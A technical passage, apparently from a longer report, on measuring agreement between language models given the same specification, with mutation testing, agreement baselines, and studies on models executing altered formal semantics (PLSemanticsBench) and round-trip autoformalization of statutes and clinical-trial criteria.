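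The cases must also be independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn that treating both eyes of one dog as separate subjects makes results look more precise than they are. Similarly, a thousand invoices generated from ten templates may have an effective sample size closer to ten than to a thousand, because a model that handles one invoice correctly will probably handle the other 99 from its template correctly too.

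### Searching for separating cases

Random sampling estimates how often two readings differ, but deliberately chosen inputs are usually better for finding out whether they differ at all.

The basic technique is differential testing, which runs the same input through two systems and flags any mismatch. The tester doesn't need to know which answer is right, so the method works even where the specification leaves a point open. In Ron and colleagues' version, one of the two systems is a reference implementation, which they checked with 82 tests of its own. A reference can expose an error that all the models share, but it also makes one programmer's reading the standard, so a reasonable alternative reading of an ambiguous passage counts as a failure.

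Fuzzing generates inputs automatically. Nogueira and colleagues used a tool that makes small changes to existing test inputs and keeps those that send a reference program down a new path. This requires monitoring the program as it runs, and a language model working from a prompt has no comparable list of branches to cover. A tester can still fuzz the reference program and give the resulting inputs to the models. Nogueira and colleagues used these inputs only to select problems, because some might break the problems' constraints, and built new tests for the experiment. With a specification, invalid inputs would produce disagreements about cases that its rules don't cover.

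Mutation testing checks whether a set of test cases is demanding enough. The tester makes a small change to a program, such as replacing one number with another, and sees whether any test gives a different result. The mutation score is the share of changed programs that the tests detect. The test suites of Nogueira and colleagues scored 86.1 percent on average, and some of the changed programs they missed behaved exactly like the original.

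The same technique can be applied to a specification, with each mutant standing for a possible misreading. The parcel rule, `if x > 10 then 2·(x − 10) else 0`, has mutants of varying difficulty:

| Change to the rule | Deliveries that reveal it |
|---|---|
| 2 becomes 3 | Any above ten parcels |
| x − 10 becomes x − 9 | Any above ten parcels |
| x > 10 becomes x > 11 | Only eleven parcels |
| x > 10 becomes x ≥ 10 | None, since the fee at ten is zero either way |

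Tests on 3, 5, 8 and 20 parcels detect the first two changes but miss a reader who starts charging at twelve parcels. A test on eleven parcels detects that reader's error. The last change doesn't affect any fee, so the tester should leave it out of the score. This method works well on tables of exact rules. In the migration specification of Grynets and colleagues, changing the limit for PostgreSQL's `integer` type from nine digits to ten would show that the tests need a ten-digit column.

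If the tester can write a suspected misreading as a formula, a solver can search for a separating case directly. Neither a solver nor a set of mutants will reveal a misreading unlike any the tester thought of, so random cases are still worth running.

Cases found in these ways prove that two readings differ, but they can't be used to estimate how often. If half of a test set consists of odd negative balances, the disagreement rate reflects the tester's choice of inputs. A careful tester reports results on deliberately chosen cases separately from results on a random sample.

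### Baselines for an agreement score

If models from two vendors agree on 92 percent of cases under a specification, they could agree because the specification is clear or because they already shared the same habits. Their disagreement on the other 8 percent could come from different readings or ordinary randomness.

In the no-specification control, the same models receive the same cases without the specification. If they still agree on 90 percent of cases, the specification accounts for at most a small part of the 92 percent agreement measured with it.

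Models can follow a specification more closely and still show little gain in agreement over the control. Suppose the specification reverses a shared default in 20 cases. Without the specification, both models follow the default and agree on all 20. With it, one model applies the new rule every time and the other applies it in ten cases, so they agree on only ten. Agreement has fallen even though both models have moved towards the specification. The tester should therefore count how often each model follows the rule as well as how often the models match. Cases where the rule departs from normal practice are the most informative, and a deliberately altered specification, like the toy language in which the plus sign subtracts, contains many of them.

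The same-model baseline shows how much agreement was possible. A language model usually chooses among possible answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so it can disagree with itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that split their probability between two options 49 to 51 and 51 to 49. Their preferred answers are opposite, but the models hardly differ. Goel and colleagues therefore measure the chance that two sampled answers match. If the models assign option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), that chance is:

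Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

They average this over all questions and then correct for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, in the same form as kappa.

For two independent runs of one model, the formula becomes Σ p₁(o)². A model that allows a payment with probability 0.9 therefore agrees with itself only 82 percent of the time. The expected agreement between two models cannot exceed the average of their agreements with themselves, and it falls below that average by half the sum of (p₁(o) − p₂(o))². If one vendor's model agrees with itself on 94 percent of cases and the other's on 90 percent, their expected agreement with each other is at most 92 percent. The two models in the example reach this maximum, so replacing one with the other adds no disagreement beyond what each already has with itself. If their agreement were 75 percent, the 17-point gap would reflect a real difference in how they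 answer.

Repeated runs show how much any of these figures would vary from one run to the next. If the 92 and the 90 percent came from separate samples of 100 cases each, the standard error of their difference would be about four points, so a gain of two points could easily be noise. Ron and colleagues generated one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and acknowledge that a rerun would probably change the exact failure counts. Nogueira and colleagues took five samples from each model in each setting, which let them compare pairs from the same model with pairs from different models.

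Tieman and Markou also ran each model five times per question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other. Suppose the right answer is −4. One model answers −3 in four of its five runs, the other answers −3 in three, and both answer −4 in the rest. In 12 of the 25 pairs both answers are −3, and in 2 both are correct. Tieman and Markou exclude the pairs in which both are correct, so the agreement is 12/23, or 0.52. Comparing only each model's most common answer would have shown complete agreement on −3 and hidden that both models are sometimes correct.

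Repeating runs doesn't replace testing more cases. Running 100 payments five times gives a better estimate of how the models handle those payments, but it doesn't show how they would handle an overdrawn account if none of the payments involves one.

### Comparing internal representations

All these measures use only the models' answers. Goel and colleagues call this functional similarity and contrast it with representational similarity, which compares weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

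To compare models of different sizes, a researcher can record each model's activations on the same cases and calculate how similar that model's activations are for each pair of cases. This produces one table per model, with a row and a column for each case, so the researcher can compare the tables directly. If one model groups negative balances together and another doesn't, the researcher has a reason to test negative balances, even if the models have agreed on everything so far.

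A close match between the tables would be limited evidence that two models apply the same rule for dividing a balance, since similar processing of English could also lead both to group long invoices together. To establish that a group of activations carries the rule, the researcher would have to change those activations and check that the answers change as the rule predicts. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that one model's numerical representations of text can be translated into another's, which gives some reason to expect similarities across models. They suggest that such findings may help explain why different models make the same errors.

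Outsiders can't make this comparison on closed models because the vendors' interfaces return text, and sometimes probabilities, but no weights or activations. To compare two closed models from different vendors, both companies would have to run the analysis or give access to a third party they both trust.

Tieman and Markou looked for evidence of the underlying process in text alone. They compressed the responses of 38 models to open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs. Two responses that share many patterns take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. Models whose responses shared fewer patterns also tended to make fewer of the same errors on other tasks, after adjusting for character frequency, similarity of meaning and general ability. The association was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and the prompts involved no specification. They add that a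 finite set of outputs does not identify a unique mechanism, since the patterns could come from a model's weights, its later training, its instructions or the way it samples answers.

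## Experiments in which models execute a formal semantics

The experiments in which Thimmaiah and colleagues had models run programs under formal rules use a set of tests called PLSemanticsBench. They gave the same rules to eleven models from five vendors:

- GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google
- Llama 3.3 70B from Meta
- QwQ 32B and two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba
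- three models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models further

These experiments scored each model against the correct answer, not against the other models. The scores still limit how much any two models could have agreed.

### The language and one of its rules

The language, C*, is a cut-down C with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and while loops. Its small-step semantics has 78 rules. Its other semantics, written in K, a framework for defining programming languages, has 36 because one K rule often covers several small steps. A model receives one version at a time, with an instruction to use only the rules provided.

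This is the small-step rule that carries out an addition:

```
     v3 = v1 + v2
----------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩ → v3
```

If the condition above the line holds, the step below it may happen. The angle brackets contain the expression to evaluate, the current values of the variables (σ) and a list of the loops currently running (χ). v1, v2 and v3 stand for numbers, so the rule applies to 3 + 5 but not yet to a + 5.

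Suppose a is 3 in σ. One rule replaces a with its value, and another allows that replacement inside a sum, so a + 5 becomes 3 + 5. This now matches the pattern below the line, with v1 = 3 and v2 = 5. The condition above the line makes v3 equal to 8, so 8 replaces the sum.

The rule for division is similar, with v3 = v1/v2 above the line and the added condition that v2 is not zero. As printed, the rule does not define how to round, so the small-step version does not determine the result of −7/2. The K version uses an operation built into the K tool, which a model with only the prompt cannot run, so with either version the model has to rely on its own understanding of integer division.

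### Two ways to alter the rules

The first alteration swaps the meanings of familiar operators in pairs: addition with subtraction, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The remainder operator, the assignment sign and words such as `while` and `break` keep their meanings.

The second alteration replaces all the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which will be rare in a model's training data. The rules define what each letter does. A model has no familiar meanings for these letters to override, but it can't recognise a loop or a sum without consulting the rules.

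One test program adds the even numbers from 3 to 8 in a loop that runs while a counter `i` is at most `r`, which is 8. The total is 18. Thimmaiah and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they also rewrote the programs to match the exchanged operators, but this program is a separating case either way. If they rewrote it, the loop condition becomes `i >= r`, which means "at most" under the exchanged rules, so the right total is still 18. A reader who keeps the ordinary meaning will think the loop never starts and answer 0. If they left the program alone, the right answer is 0 and the ordinary reading gives 18.

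The prompt also includes a worked example that sets a to 10 and b to 23 and assigns their sum, 33, to a third variable. The template has a placeholder in place of the plus sign. When the operators are exchanged, the example presumably shows 10 − 23 evaluating to 33, so a model would have had a demonstration as well as the rule.

### Final states of short programs

In the main task, a model predicts the value of every variable when the program ends, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The short programs are 162 solutions to coding exercises, which Thimmaiah and colleagues adapted by hand from C++. Half have 19 lines or fewer. These are the percentages of programs that six of the models got right, with the small-step rules in the last three columns:

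| Model | No rules | Standard meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |

The first four models' scores with standard meanings would give an operator no reason to expect trouble from combining them, but their scores with exchanged meanings range from 7 to 98 percent. Random variation doesn't explain the gaps, because the standard deviation across three runs was at most 5.2 points and usually below 2.

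The column without rules is the no-specification control. C* looks so much like C that a model can run most of these programs from its knowledge of C. GPT-5-mini got every program right without the rules, so its perfect score with them is no evidence that it used them. Some weaker models scored lower with the rules. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B answered without written reasoning, its score fell from 50 percent without the rules to 33 percent with them.

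Misunderstanding the notation doesn't explain most of the models' trouble with exchanged operators. Thimmaiah and colleagues first tested understanding with multiple-choice questions in which a model matched a formal rule to its English description, or the reverse. Where possible, the wrong options came from closely related rules. Most models scored close to 100 percent, including on the altered rules. GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored lowest, at around 80 to 90 percent, and mixed up neighbouring rules. The Qwen model, for instance, always confused the rule that evaluates the right-hand side of a remainder operation with the rule that computes the remainder. Most of the models could therefore identify what a rule meant when asked about it directly, but many still didn't apply it when they ran a program.

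### What the scores imply about agreement

Each program has one correct final state, so two models agree if both are right and disagree if only one is. If both are wrong, they may or may not agree. These facts are enough to set limits on how often the models agree.

For every 100 programs with standard meanings, QwQ is wrong on 2 and Gemini on 1, so they must agree on at least 97. With exchanged meanings, QwQ is right on 7 and Gemini is wrong on 2. They can both be right on at most 7 and both be wrong on at most 2, so they can agree on at most 9.

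For two models with accuracies a and b, the general limits are:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

The scores are rounded averages over three runs, so the limits apply to average agreement and could be off by about a point. For the four strongest models under the small-step rules, they are, in percent:

| Pair | Standard meanings | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ and Gemini | 97 to 99 | 5 to 9 |
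| QwQ and GPT-5-mini | 98 | 0 to 28 |
| QwQ and o3-mini | 98 | 0 to 44 |
| o3-mini and GPT-5-mini | 100 | 42 to 84 |
| o3-mini and Gemini | 99 | 61 to 65 |
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini | 99 | 77 to 81 |

With exchanged meanings, the two OpenAI models could agree anywhere from 42 to 84 percent of the time, because both make many mistakes and the scores don't show whether they make the same ones. The range is widest for QwQ and DeepSeek's Qwen 32B, which score 7 and 3 percent and could agree anywhere from 0 to 96 percent of the time. If both calculated carefully with the ordinary meanings instead, their agreement would be near the top of that range even though neither had followed the specification.

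Without any rules, GPT-5-mini was right on every program and Gemini on 93 percent, so they agreed on 93 percent. With the standard rules, they agreed on 99 percent. The specification can therefore account for at most about six percentage points of their agreement.

### Naming the rules and writing out the steps

Two models can reach the same final state by applying different rules, so Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to list the rules. In one task, a model receives a single statement and the current values of the variables, and lists in order the rules that execute the statement. They replaced the bodies of loops and branches with a command to halt so that the task would not also test variable tracking.

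One example is a loop that runs while n ≤ 0, where n is 100. Rule 67 opens the loop, and Rule 68 begins evaluating its condition. Rule 32 evaluates the left side of the comparison, using Rule 1 to look up n. Rule 35 evaluates the comparison to false, and Rule 69 ends the loop.

On this task, Gemini scored 94 percent under the standard small-step rules, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini each scored 80, and QwQ scored 49. With the K rules, all four scored above 90 percent. Part of the difference may come from how the task counts rules. Strictly, Rule 68 applies twice in the example, once when n becomes 100 and again when the comparison becomes false, but the expected answer lists it once. A model has to infer that convention from the example because the semantics doesn't contain it.

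The hardest task requires a complete trace, with every rule in order and the value of every variable after each step. Seven of the eleven models never produced a correct one. Under the standard small-step rules, Gemini correctly traced 32 percent of the short programs, GPT-5-mini 17 percent, o3-mini 5 percent and QwQ none, although QwQ had correctly predicted 98 percent of the final states.

The models are probably better at individual steps than these scores suggest. The median short program takes 20 steps, and a model with an independent 94 percent chance of getting each step right would complete a 20-step trace without error only 29 percent of the time. Still, these models would be of little help to an auditor who wanted to compare two agents' traces line by line, because almost all the agreement they demonstrated was in final results.

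### Longer programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues tried three of the models on two sets of longer programs. A Qwen model translated the first set from C++ solutions to programming-contest problems, and they kept only translations that passed a test. The median length is 106 lines. A fuzzer generated the second set at random, with a median of 794 lines and many nested loops. These are the percentages of correct final states under the small-step rules:

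| Programs | Model | Standard meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Translated | QwQ 32B | 82 | 4 | 63 |
| Generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| Generated | GPT-5-mini | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Generated | QwQ 32B | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Even when every symbol has its usual meaning, the scores guarantee little agreement on the generated programs. Gemini and GPT-5-mini must agree on 99 percent of the short programs, but they could agree on anywhere from 24 to 86 percent of the generated ones.

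The number of steps alone doesn't explain this fall, because both sets of longer programs take about the same number of steps to run, with medians of 180 and 190. The generated programs have far more text and far more tangled dependencies between variables. For most models, the best predictor of failure on these programs was the number of assignments executed, which is consistent with models losing track of values.

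The scores for complete states also leave out a lot of partial success. In an average generated program, Gemini got 95 percent of the variables right and GPT-5-mini got 84 percent. Two agents that need to agree on only one figure from a long calculation might therefore do so more often than the scores suggest. If they had to agree on a whole ledger, the scores for complete states would be the better guide.

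### Ignoring the rule or failing to carry it out

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what they learned about symbols in training instead of following the rules in the prompt. The results could also reflect a less serious failure, in which a model usually applies the new meaning, such as subtraction for plus, but occasionally reverts to the old one. A model that applied the exchanged meaning correctly 88 percent of the time would get through 20 such operations without an error in only about 8 percent of programs, close to QwQ's score of 7.

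The results with new symbols count against this. A model has to look up every new operator and keyword, which should be at least as much work as remembering a few swaps. Yet QwQ scored 86 percent with the new symbols, and o3-mini scored 95 percent. The difficulty seems to come specifically from symbols that already mean something else.

The scores with step-by-step reasoning are even better evidence that models calculate with the ordinary meanings of exchanged operators. When Llama answered directly, it scored 25 percent with standard meanings, 12 percent with new symbols and 5 percent with exchanged meanings. When it reasoned step by step, the first two scores rose to 77 and 48 percent, but the third fell to 2 percent. That drop fits a model that uses the ordinary meanings, since more careful work would then lead it to the wrong answer more reliably. If exchanged operators were only harder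 to work with, reasoning should have helped at least a little. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen2.5 model show the same pattern.

With exchanged meanings, QwQ scored 7 percent under the small-step rules but 71 percent under the K rules, on the same programs with the same exchanges. It could apply the exchanged meanings instead of the usual ones, but whether it did so depended on how the rules were written.

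One possible reason is the notation. In the small-step rule for addition, the same plus sign appears above the line, where it is ordinary mathematics, and below it, where it is a symbol of C*. After the exchange, the rule for the C* plus sign has a minus sign above the line and a plus sign below. K uses `+Int` for its own addition, which distinguishes it from the C* plus sign. Notation can't be the only reason, since o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63 percent) than with K (41 percent). An operator combining these two models couldn't choose a notation that suits both.

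Results on the task of naming rules also suggest that the kind of question affects how well a model follows altered rules. Under the small-step rules, exchanging the operators lowered QwQ's score by only 5 points on that task, compared with 91 points on final states. A model has to consult the list to give a rule's number, but it can produce a final state using the operators' usual meanings. The prompt for naming rules also warns against using general programming knowledge. But the two drops aren't directly comparable, because single statements give a model fewer chances to make an error and some contain no exchanged operator.

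The scores cannot fully settle the question, because a wrong answer that matches ordinary arithmetic is scored the same as any other wrong answer. On this evidence, reliance on priors is the better explanation for Llama, DeepSeek's Qwen 32B and QwQ under the small-step rules. It is a poor explanation for Gemini, which followed the exchanged rules on 98 percent of the short programs. On the generated programs, Gemini lost 30 points with exchanged meanings and 22 with new symbols. These losses are more even than the other models' and look more like slips in a long calculation.

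### Predicting how a program ends

Predicting final states and traces requires a model to keep track of many values, so low scores might reflect trouble tracking values more than trouble reading rules. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked for a much shorter answer. A model receives the same kind of rules and a C* program, and decides whether the program runs successfully or stops with an error. If the program stops with an error, the model must also give the number of the rule that makes it an error.

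They took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each, for a total of 2,946. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Random answers score about 17 percent. All the models had public weights. The best from each vendor scored as follows on the short programs with the small-step rules, again in percent:

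| Model | Standard meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral), reasoning step by step | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (Alibaba), reasoning step by step | 97 | 78 | 68 |

DeepSeek's Qwen 32B had got only 3 percent of final states right with exchanged meanings, and the design of this task probably accounts for most of the rise to 71 percent. Of the five faults, only division by zero involves an exchanged operator. Marinov and colleagues rewrote the programs to match the exchanged rules, so a faulty `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to anyone who reads the star as multiplication. The other four faults look the same as they did before the exchange.

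A model that ignored the exchange could therefore still be right on about 83 percent of programs. This figure is rough because exchanged comparisons can also change which lines a program reaches. No model scored above 81 percent on short programs with exchanged meanings, under either version of the rules, so the totals give no evidence that any of these models followed the exchanged rule for division. Marinov and colleagues found that the models became worse at spotting division by zero in particular, as would happen if they ignored the exchange.

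This also explains why the two studies seem to conflict. Across all the models in the exit-code study, new symbols lowered the median score on short programs by 32 points, while exchanged meanings lowered it by only 19. For final states, exchanged meanings had the larger effect. New symbols replace every operator and keyword, including `break` and `continue`, while the exchange directly affects one kind of fault.

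An operator is worse off when two models ignore the same rule than when they openly disagree. Given their scores, Ministral and DeepSeek's model could agree on anywhere from 49 to 93 percent of the short programs with exchanged meanings. If both ignore the exchange, both will accept `3045 * 0`, and using one to review the other will not catch the mistake.

Long programs remained difficult even when the answer was shorter. With standard meanings, Ministral fell from 99 percent on the short programs to 76 percent on the long, generated ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 97 to 77 percent. DeepSeek's model did better on the generated programs, at 90 percent.

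Both studies leave out the models that matter most to an operator choosing a model today, since neither includes a flagship model released in 2026 or any model from Anthropic. The newest closed models in PLSemanticsBench are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and the exit-code study has no closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro already handled exchanged operators almost perfectly in short programs, so newer models may well agree on those. They have more room to differ on the long generated programs.

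In some of the remaining errors on short programs, the model found the fault but cited the wrong rule. One five-line program set a variable to zero on its third line and took a remainder after dividing by it on the fourth. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that this was a remainder by zero, but cited Rule 24, which concerns minus signs, instead of Rule 23. In another program, Qwen2.5-Coder noticed that a stray `continue` made the program invalid but cited the rule for a stray `break`. Two agents that only had to reject invalid programs would still agree in both cases, but they would disagree about the penalty if their contract set a different one for each rule.

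## Experiments in which models translate specifications

The models that ran C* programs were given formal rules, but agents at work often have to write their own, for example by turning a contract into a formula that a solver can use. Translating ordinary text into a formal language is called formalization. If two models formalize the same contract differently, they will work from different rules, even if each applies its own carefully.

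### Round trips through English

A solver can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with a sentence. In a round trip, a model describes a formula in English, the tester clears the model's context, and the model turns the description back into a formula. The solver can then check whether the new formula is equivalent to the original.

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, built a benchmark in which a model translates a formula into words and back. The first trip turns the starting formula φ₀ into φ₁, a second trip starts from φ₁, and so on. A model maintains truth in translation if φₙ is equivalent to φ₀ for every starting formula, every number of trips n and every sequence of outputs the model might produce. No finite test can establish this, so they ran single trips on a large sample of formulas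 and reported the share that ended in an equivalent formula.

The test allows any change that preserves meaning. If p₁ stands for "it is raining today" and p₂ for "it was sunny yesterday", a model may describe p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₁ as "it was sunny yesterday and it is raining today". Translating this description back gives p₁ ∧ p₂, which is shorter but equivalent. A small omission can make a translation fail. In one example, the original formula means that every human drinks coffee and some human does not depend on it. If the new formula leaves out the condition that whoever does not depend on coffee is human, a non-human object such as a teapot can make that half of the formula true.

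A program generated the starting formulas from grammars, so they were unlikely to appear in anyone's training data, and answers could be checked against the original formulas. Karia and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi. On logical formulas with more than 20 operators, no model succeeded more than half the time, except on one rigidly structured set that the researchers had used to tune the prompts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, also failed often on a smaller set of about 400 formulas. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Models often misplaced parentheses or misunderstood which operator applies first. This is partly because English is ambiguous, since "it is not the case that p and q" could mean either ¬(p ∧ q) or ¬p ∧ q.

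### When two errors cancel

A successful round trip doesn't prove that the English description was right. Take the joint venture's rule, `share = balance div n`, with `div` defined as in SMT-LIB and n positive. A model might describe it as "divide the balance by n and drop any fraction". That is wrong, because for a quotient of −3.5, dropping the fraction gives −3 but the formula gives −4. In a fresh context, the same model might translate that description back into `share = balance div n`, which is also wrong because a faithful formula would truncate. The solver would still report that the original and final formulas are equivalent, because they are identical.

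The 2024 version of the benchmark, which Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *∀uto∃val*, describe, lists this possibility among its limitations. The later version gives a formula for its probability:

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)·p_H

Here p_I is the chance that the description is accurate, p_A is the chance that the model formalizes a description correctly, and p_H is the chance that it recovers the original formula by luck from an inaccurate description. If p_I and p_A are both 0.9 and p_H is 0.05, two errors cancel in one round trip out of 2,000. Karia and colleagues expect this rate to fall as models improve and the number of round trips grows.

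That is reasonable for random slips, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two mistakes are independent. A model that reads `div` as "drop the fraction" will make the matching mistake on the way back almost every time. The chance of a false pass is then close to the chance of the first mistake, one in ten, rather than one in 2,000. More round trips don't help, because the model repeats both mistakes each time. A more consistent model would be better at undoing its own misreading, so p_H could rise for this kind of error as models improve.

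The earlier paper suggests asking the model for several formulas from each description and checking them all. This should catch lucky guesses but would do little about the misreading of `div`, since the model would tend to repeat it in every sample.

### Round trips that start from the law

A round trip can also start from text, as most specifications do. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. A model formalized each rule, described the formula in English, and then formalized that description. The solver Z3 compared the two formulas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each did all three steps on its own, with a fixed list of logical terms for each area of law.

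With Claude, the two formulas were equivalent for 45 percent of the traffic rules and 62 percent of the wildlife rules. With GPT, the figures were 61 and 67 percent. A repair procedure, in which a model finds the faulty step and corrects it, raised all four figures to between 79 and 86 percent. Among the rules that no repair method fixed, common problems were nested conditions, numerical limits that depend on something else, and exceptions, which the models sometimes inverted.

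This version of the test can miss errors in the first step, the one an operator would most want to check. Suppose a rule exempts hunters under 17 who are on family land, and the model's first formula leaves out the family land. An accurate description of that formula omits it too, as does an accurate formalization of the description, so the two formulas match. If the last two steps are faithful, the check passes whatever went wrong in the first. The test provides only indirect evidence about the first step, for instance because a muddled formula may be harder to describe.

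Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and looked for outside evidence. They used a smaller language model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, to compare each original rule with its reconstructed English. After repair, the model classed the pair as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas differed as when they matched, but it also flagged about 16 percent of the rules that had passed. One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing the solver's results, and found something wrong in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. That difference is in an encouraging direction, but it is small enough that it could easily be chance.

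Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that round trips accept wrong specifications. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, they had GPT-5.4 mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash formalize programming exercises. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the outputs of a reference program and rejected those of faulty ones. On the HumanEval+ exercises, the models produced at least one correct candidate for 39 percent of tasks, but the round trip accepted at least one candidate for 65 percent, so on at least a quarter of the tasks it accepted only wrong ones. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the round trip accepted at least one candidate for 52 percent of tasks, though only 13 percent had a correct one.

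### One vendor's model out, another's back

The misreading of `div` would be much easier to catch if a model from another vendor translated the English back into a formula. Given "divide the balance by n and drop any fraction", a model that didn't share the first model's misreading would write a truncating formula. The solver would then return a case where the two formulas differ, such as a balance of −7 with n = 2. The translation back would depend on the wording alone, and not on how the first model interprets a phrase.

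This arrangement is also closer to what two trading agents need. When one agent explains a rule to another, the listener needs to end up with the speaker's rule. A model's ability to decode its own descriptions doesn't show that other models can decode them.

A single failure wouldn't show which model made the mistake, so a tester should run all four combinations of two models, A and B. Suppose trips from A to A and from B to B each succeed 95 percent of the time, but trips from A to B succeed only 70 percent. Each model is consistent with itself, so the loss must come from differences in how the two use words. If B to B also succeeded only 70 percent of the time, the simpler explanation would be that B translates poorly. Errors that both models share would still cancel in every combination.

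None of the three teams ran this test. In their round trips, the same model translates in both directions. Karia and colleagues chose this design deliberately because they wanted to score each model on its own.

Amrollahi and colleagues mixed vendors only when diagnosing failed trips. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first translation in 83 percent of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97 percent on the wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT still did all the translating and repairing, the number of matching traffic rules rose from 124 to 136 out of 150, and the number of matching wildlife rules rose from 60 to 72 out of 76. A second vendor may not have been necessary for this gain. The prompt had told the model to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, and without that instruction, the share of traffic-rule diagnoses in which GPT placed the fault in the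 first translation fell from 84 percent to 9 percent. The matching formulas were also not noticeably better with Claude's diagnoses. The separate language check flagged 12.5 percent of the matching traffic rules, compared with 13.7 percent when GPT made the diagnoses.

### Two models formalize one clinical trial

A tester can give two models the same text and compare their formalizations, instead of sending one model's words to the other. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) did this with the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials. The formal language was Dafny, in which a programmer attaches conditions to a program and a verifier tries to prove that the program always meets them.

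One model, the specifier, reads a trial's eligibility criteria and extracts the numerical ones, which become a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. For a trial that admits patients aged 18 or over with a body mass index below 35, the predicate would be `age >= 18 && bmi < 35.0`. A second model, the implementer, reads the same text separately and writes a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. The implementer receives the names and types of the specifier's variables, but not the thresholds. A postcondition on the method requires its answer to equal `MatchSpec`. If the implementer wrote `age > 18`, the verifier would reject the method because it would exclude 18-year-olds whom `MatchSpec` accepts.

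When the proof goes through, the method and the predicate agree for all possible values of those variables. All the models came from OpenAI. These are the results in percent, leaving out trials for which a model produced unusable output:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Coverage gap | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3 | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0 | 27.7 | 19.3 |
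| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3 | 61.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 22.9 | 42.7 |

A coverage gap means that one model found a constraint the other missed. A contradiction means that the two models extracted incompatible constraints on the same variable. In one trial they wrote `age >= 18` and `age < 18`, which admit opposite groups of patients. In another they wrote `age > 18` and `age >= 18`, which Maji's rule also counts as a contradiction even though the two constraints differ only at 18.

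The top row is the same-model baseline. Its 59.3 percent looks low for a model working with itself, but it reflects more than randomness because the two roles had different prompts. The specifier had to follow the wording literally, while the implementer had to reason about what the trial's designers intended and could infer thresholds that the text only implied, so some disagreement is expected.

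Long lists of criteria also make complete agreement difficult. In the same-model runs, the two readings agreed completely on 79 percent of trials with one to three constraints, 53 percent with four to seven, and 15 percent with eight or more. The last figure is rough because only 13 trials had that many constraints. A modest rate of disagreement per constraint is enough to explain most of the decline. If the two readings had an independent 89 percent chance of matching on each constraint, they would agree completely on 79 percent of trials with two constraints, 56 percent with five, and 31 percent with ten.

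### Why reversing the roles mattered

Agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 53.0 to 14.3 percent when GPT-4.1-nano became the implementer. Maji points out that the swap also changed which model received which prompt, so the design can't separate a weakness of the model from an effect of the prompt.

The experiment also penalizes omissions by the implementer more than omissions by the specifier, because the implementer's method takes only the variables that the specifier found. Suppose a trial limits age, body mass index and platelet count, and the specifier notices only the age. Even if the implementer finds all three, its method can use only the age, so the proof can succeed and the trial counts as agreement. If instead the specifier finds all three and the implementer notices only the age, the method will almost certainly fail. This difference probably explains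 part of the gap, since GPT-4.1-nano found on average only 44 percent of the variables that GPT-4.1-mini had specified, while GPT-4.1-mini found 76 percent of those that GPT-4.1-nano had specified.

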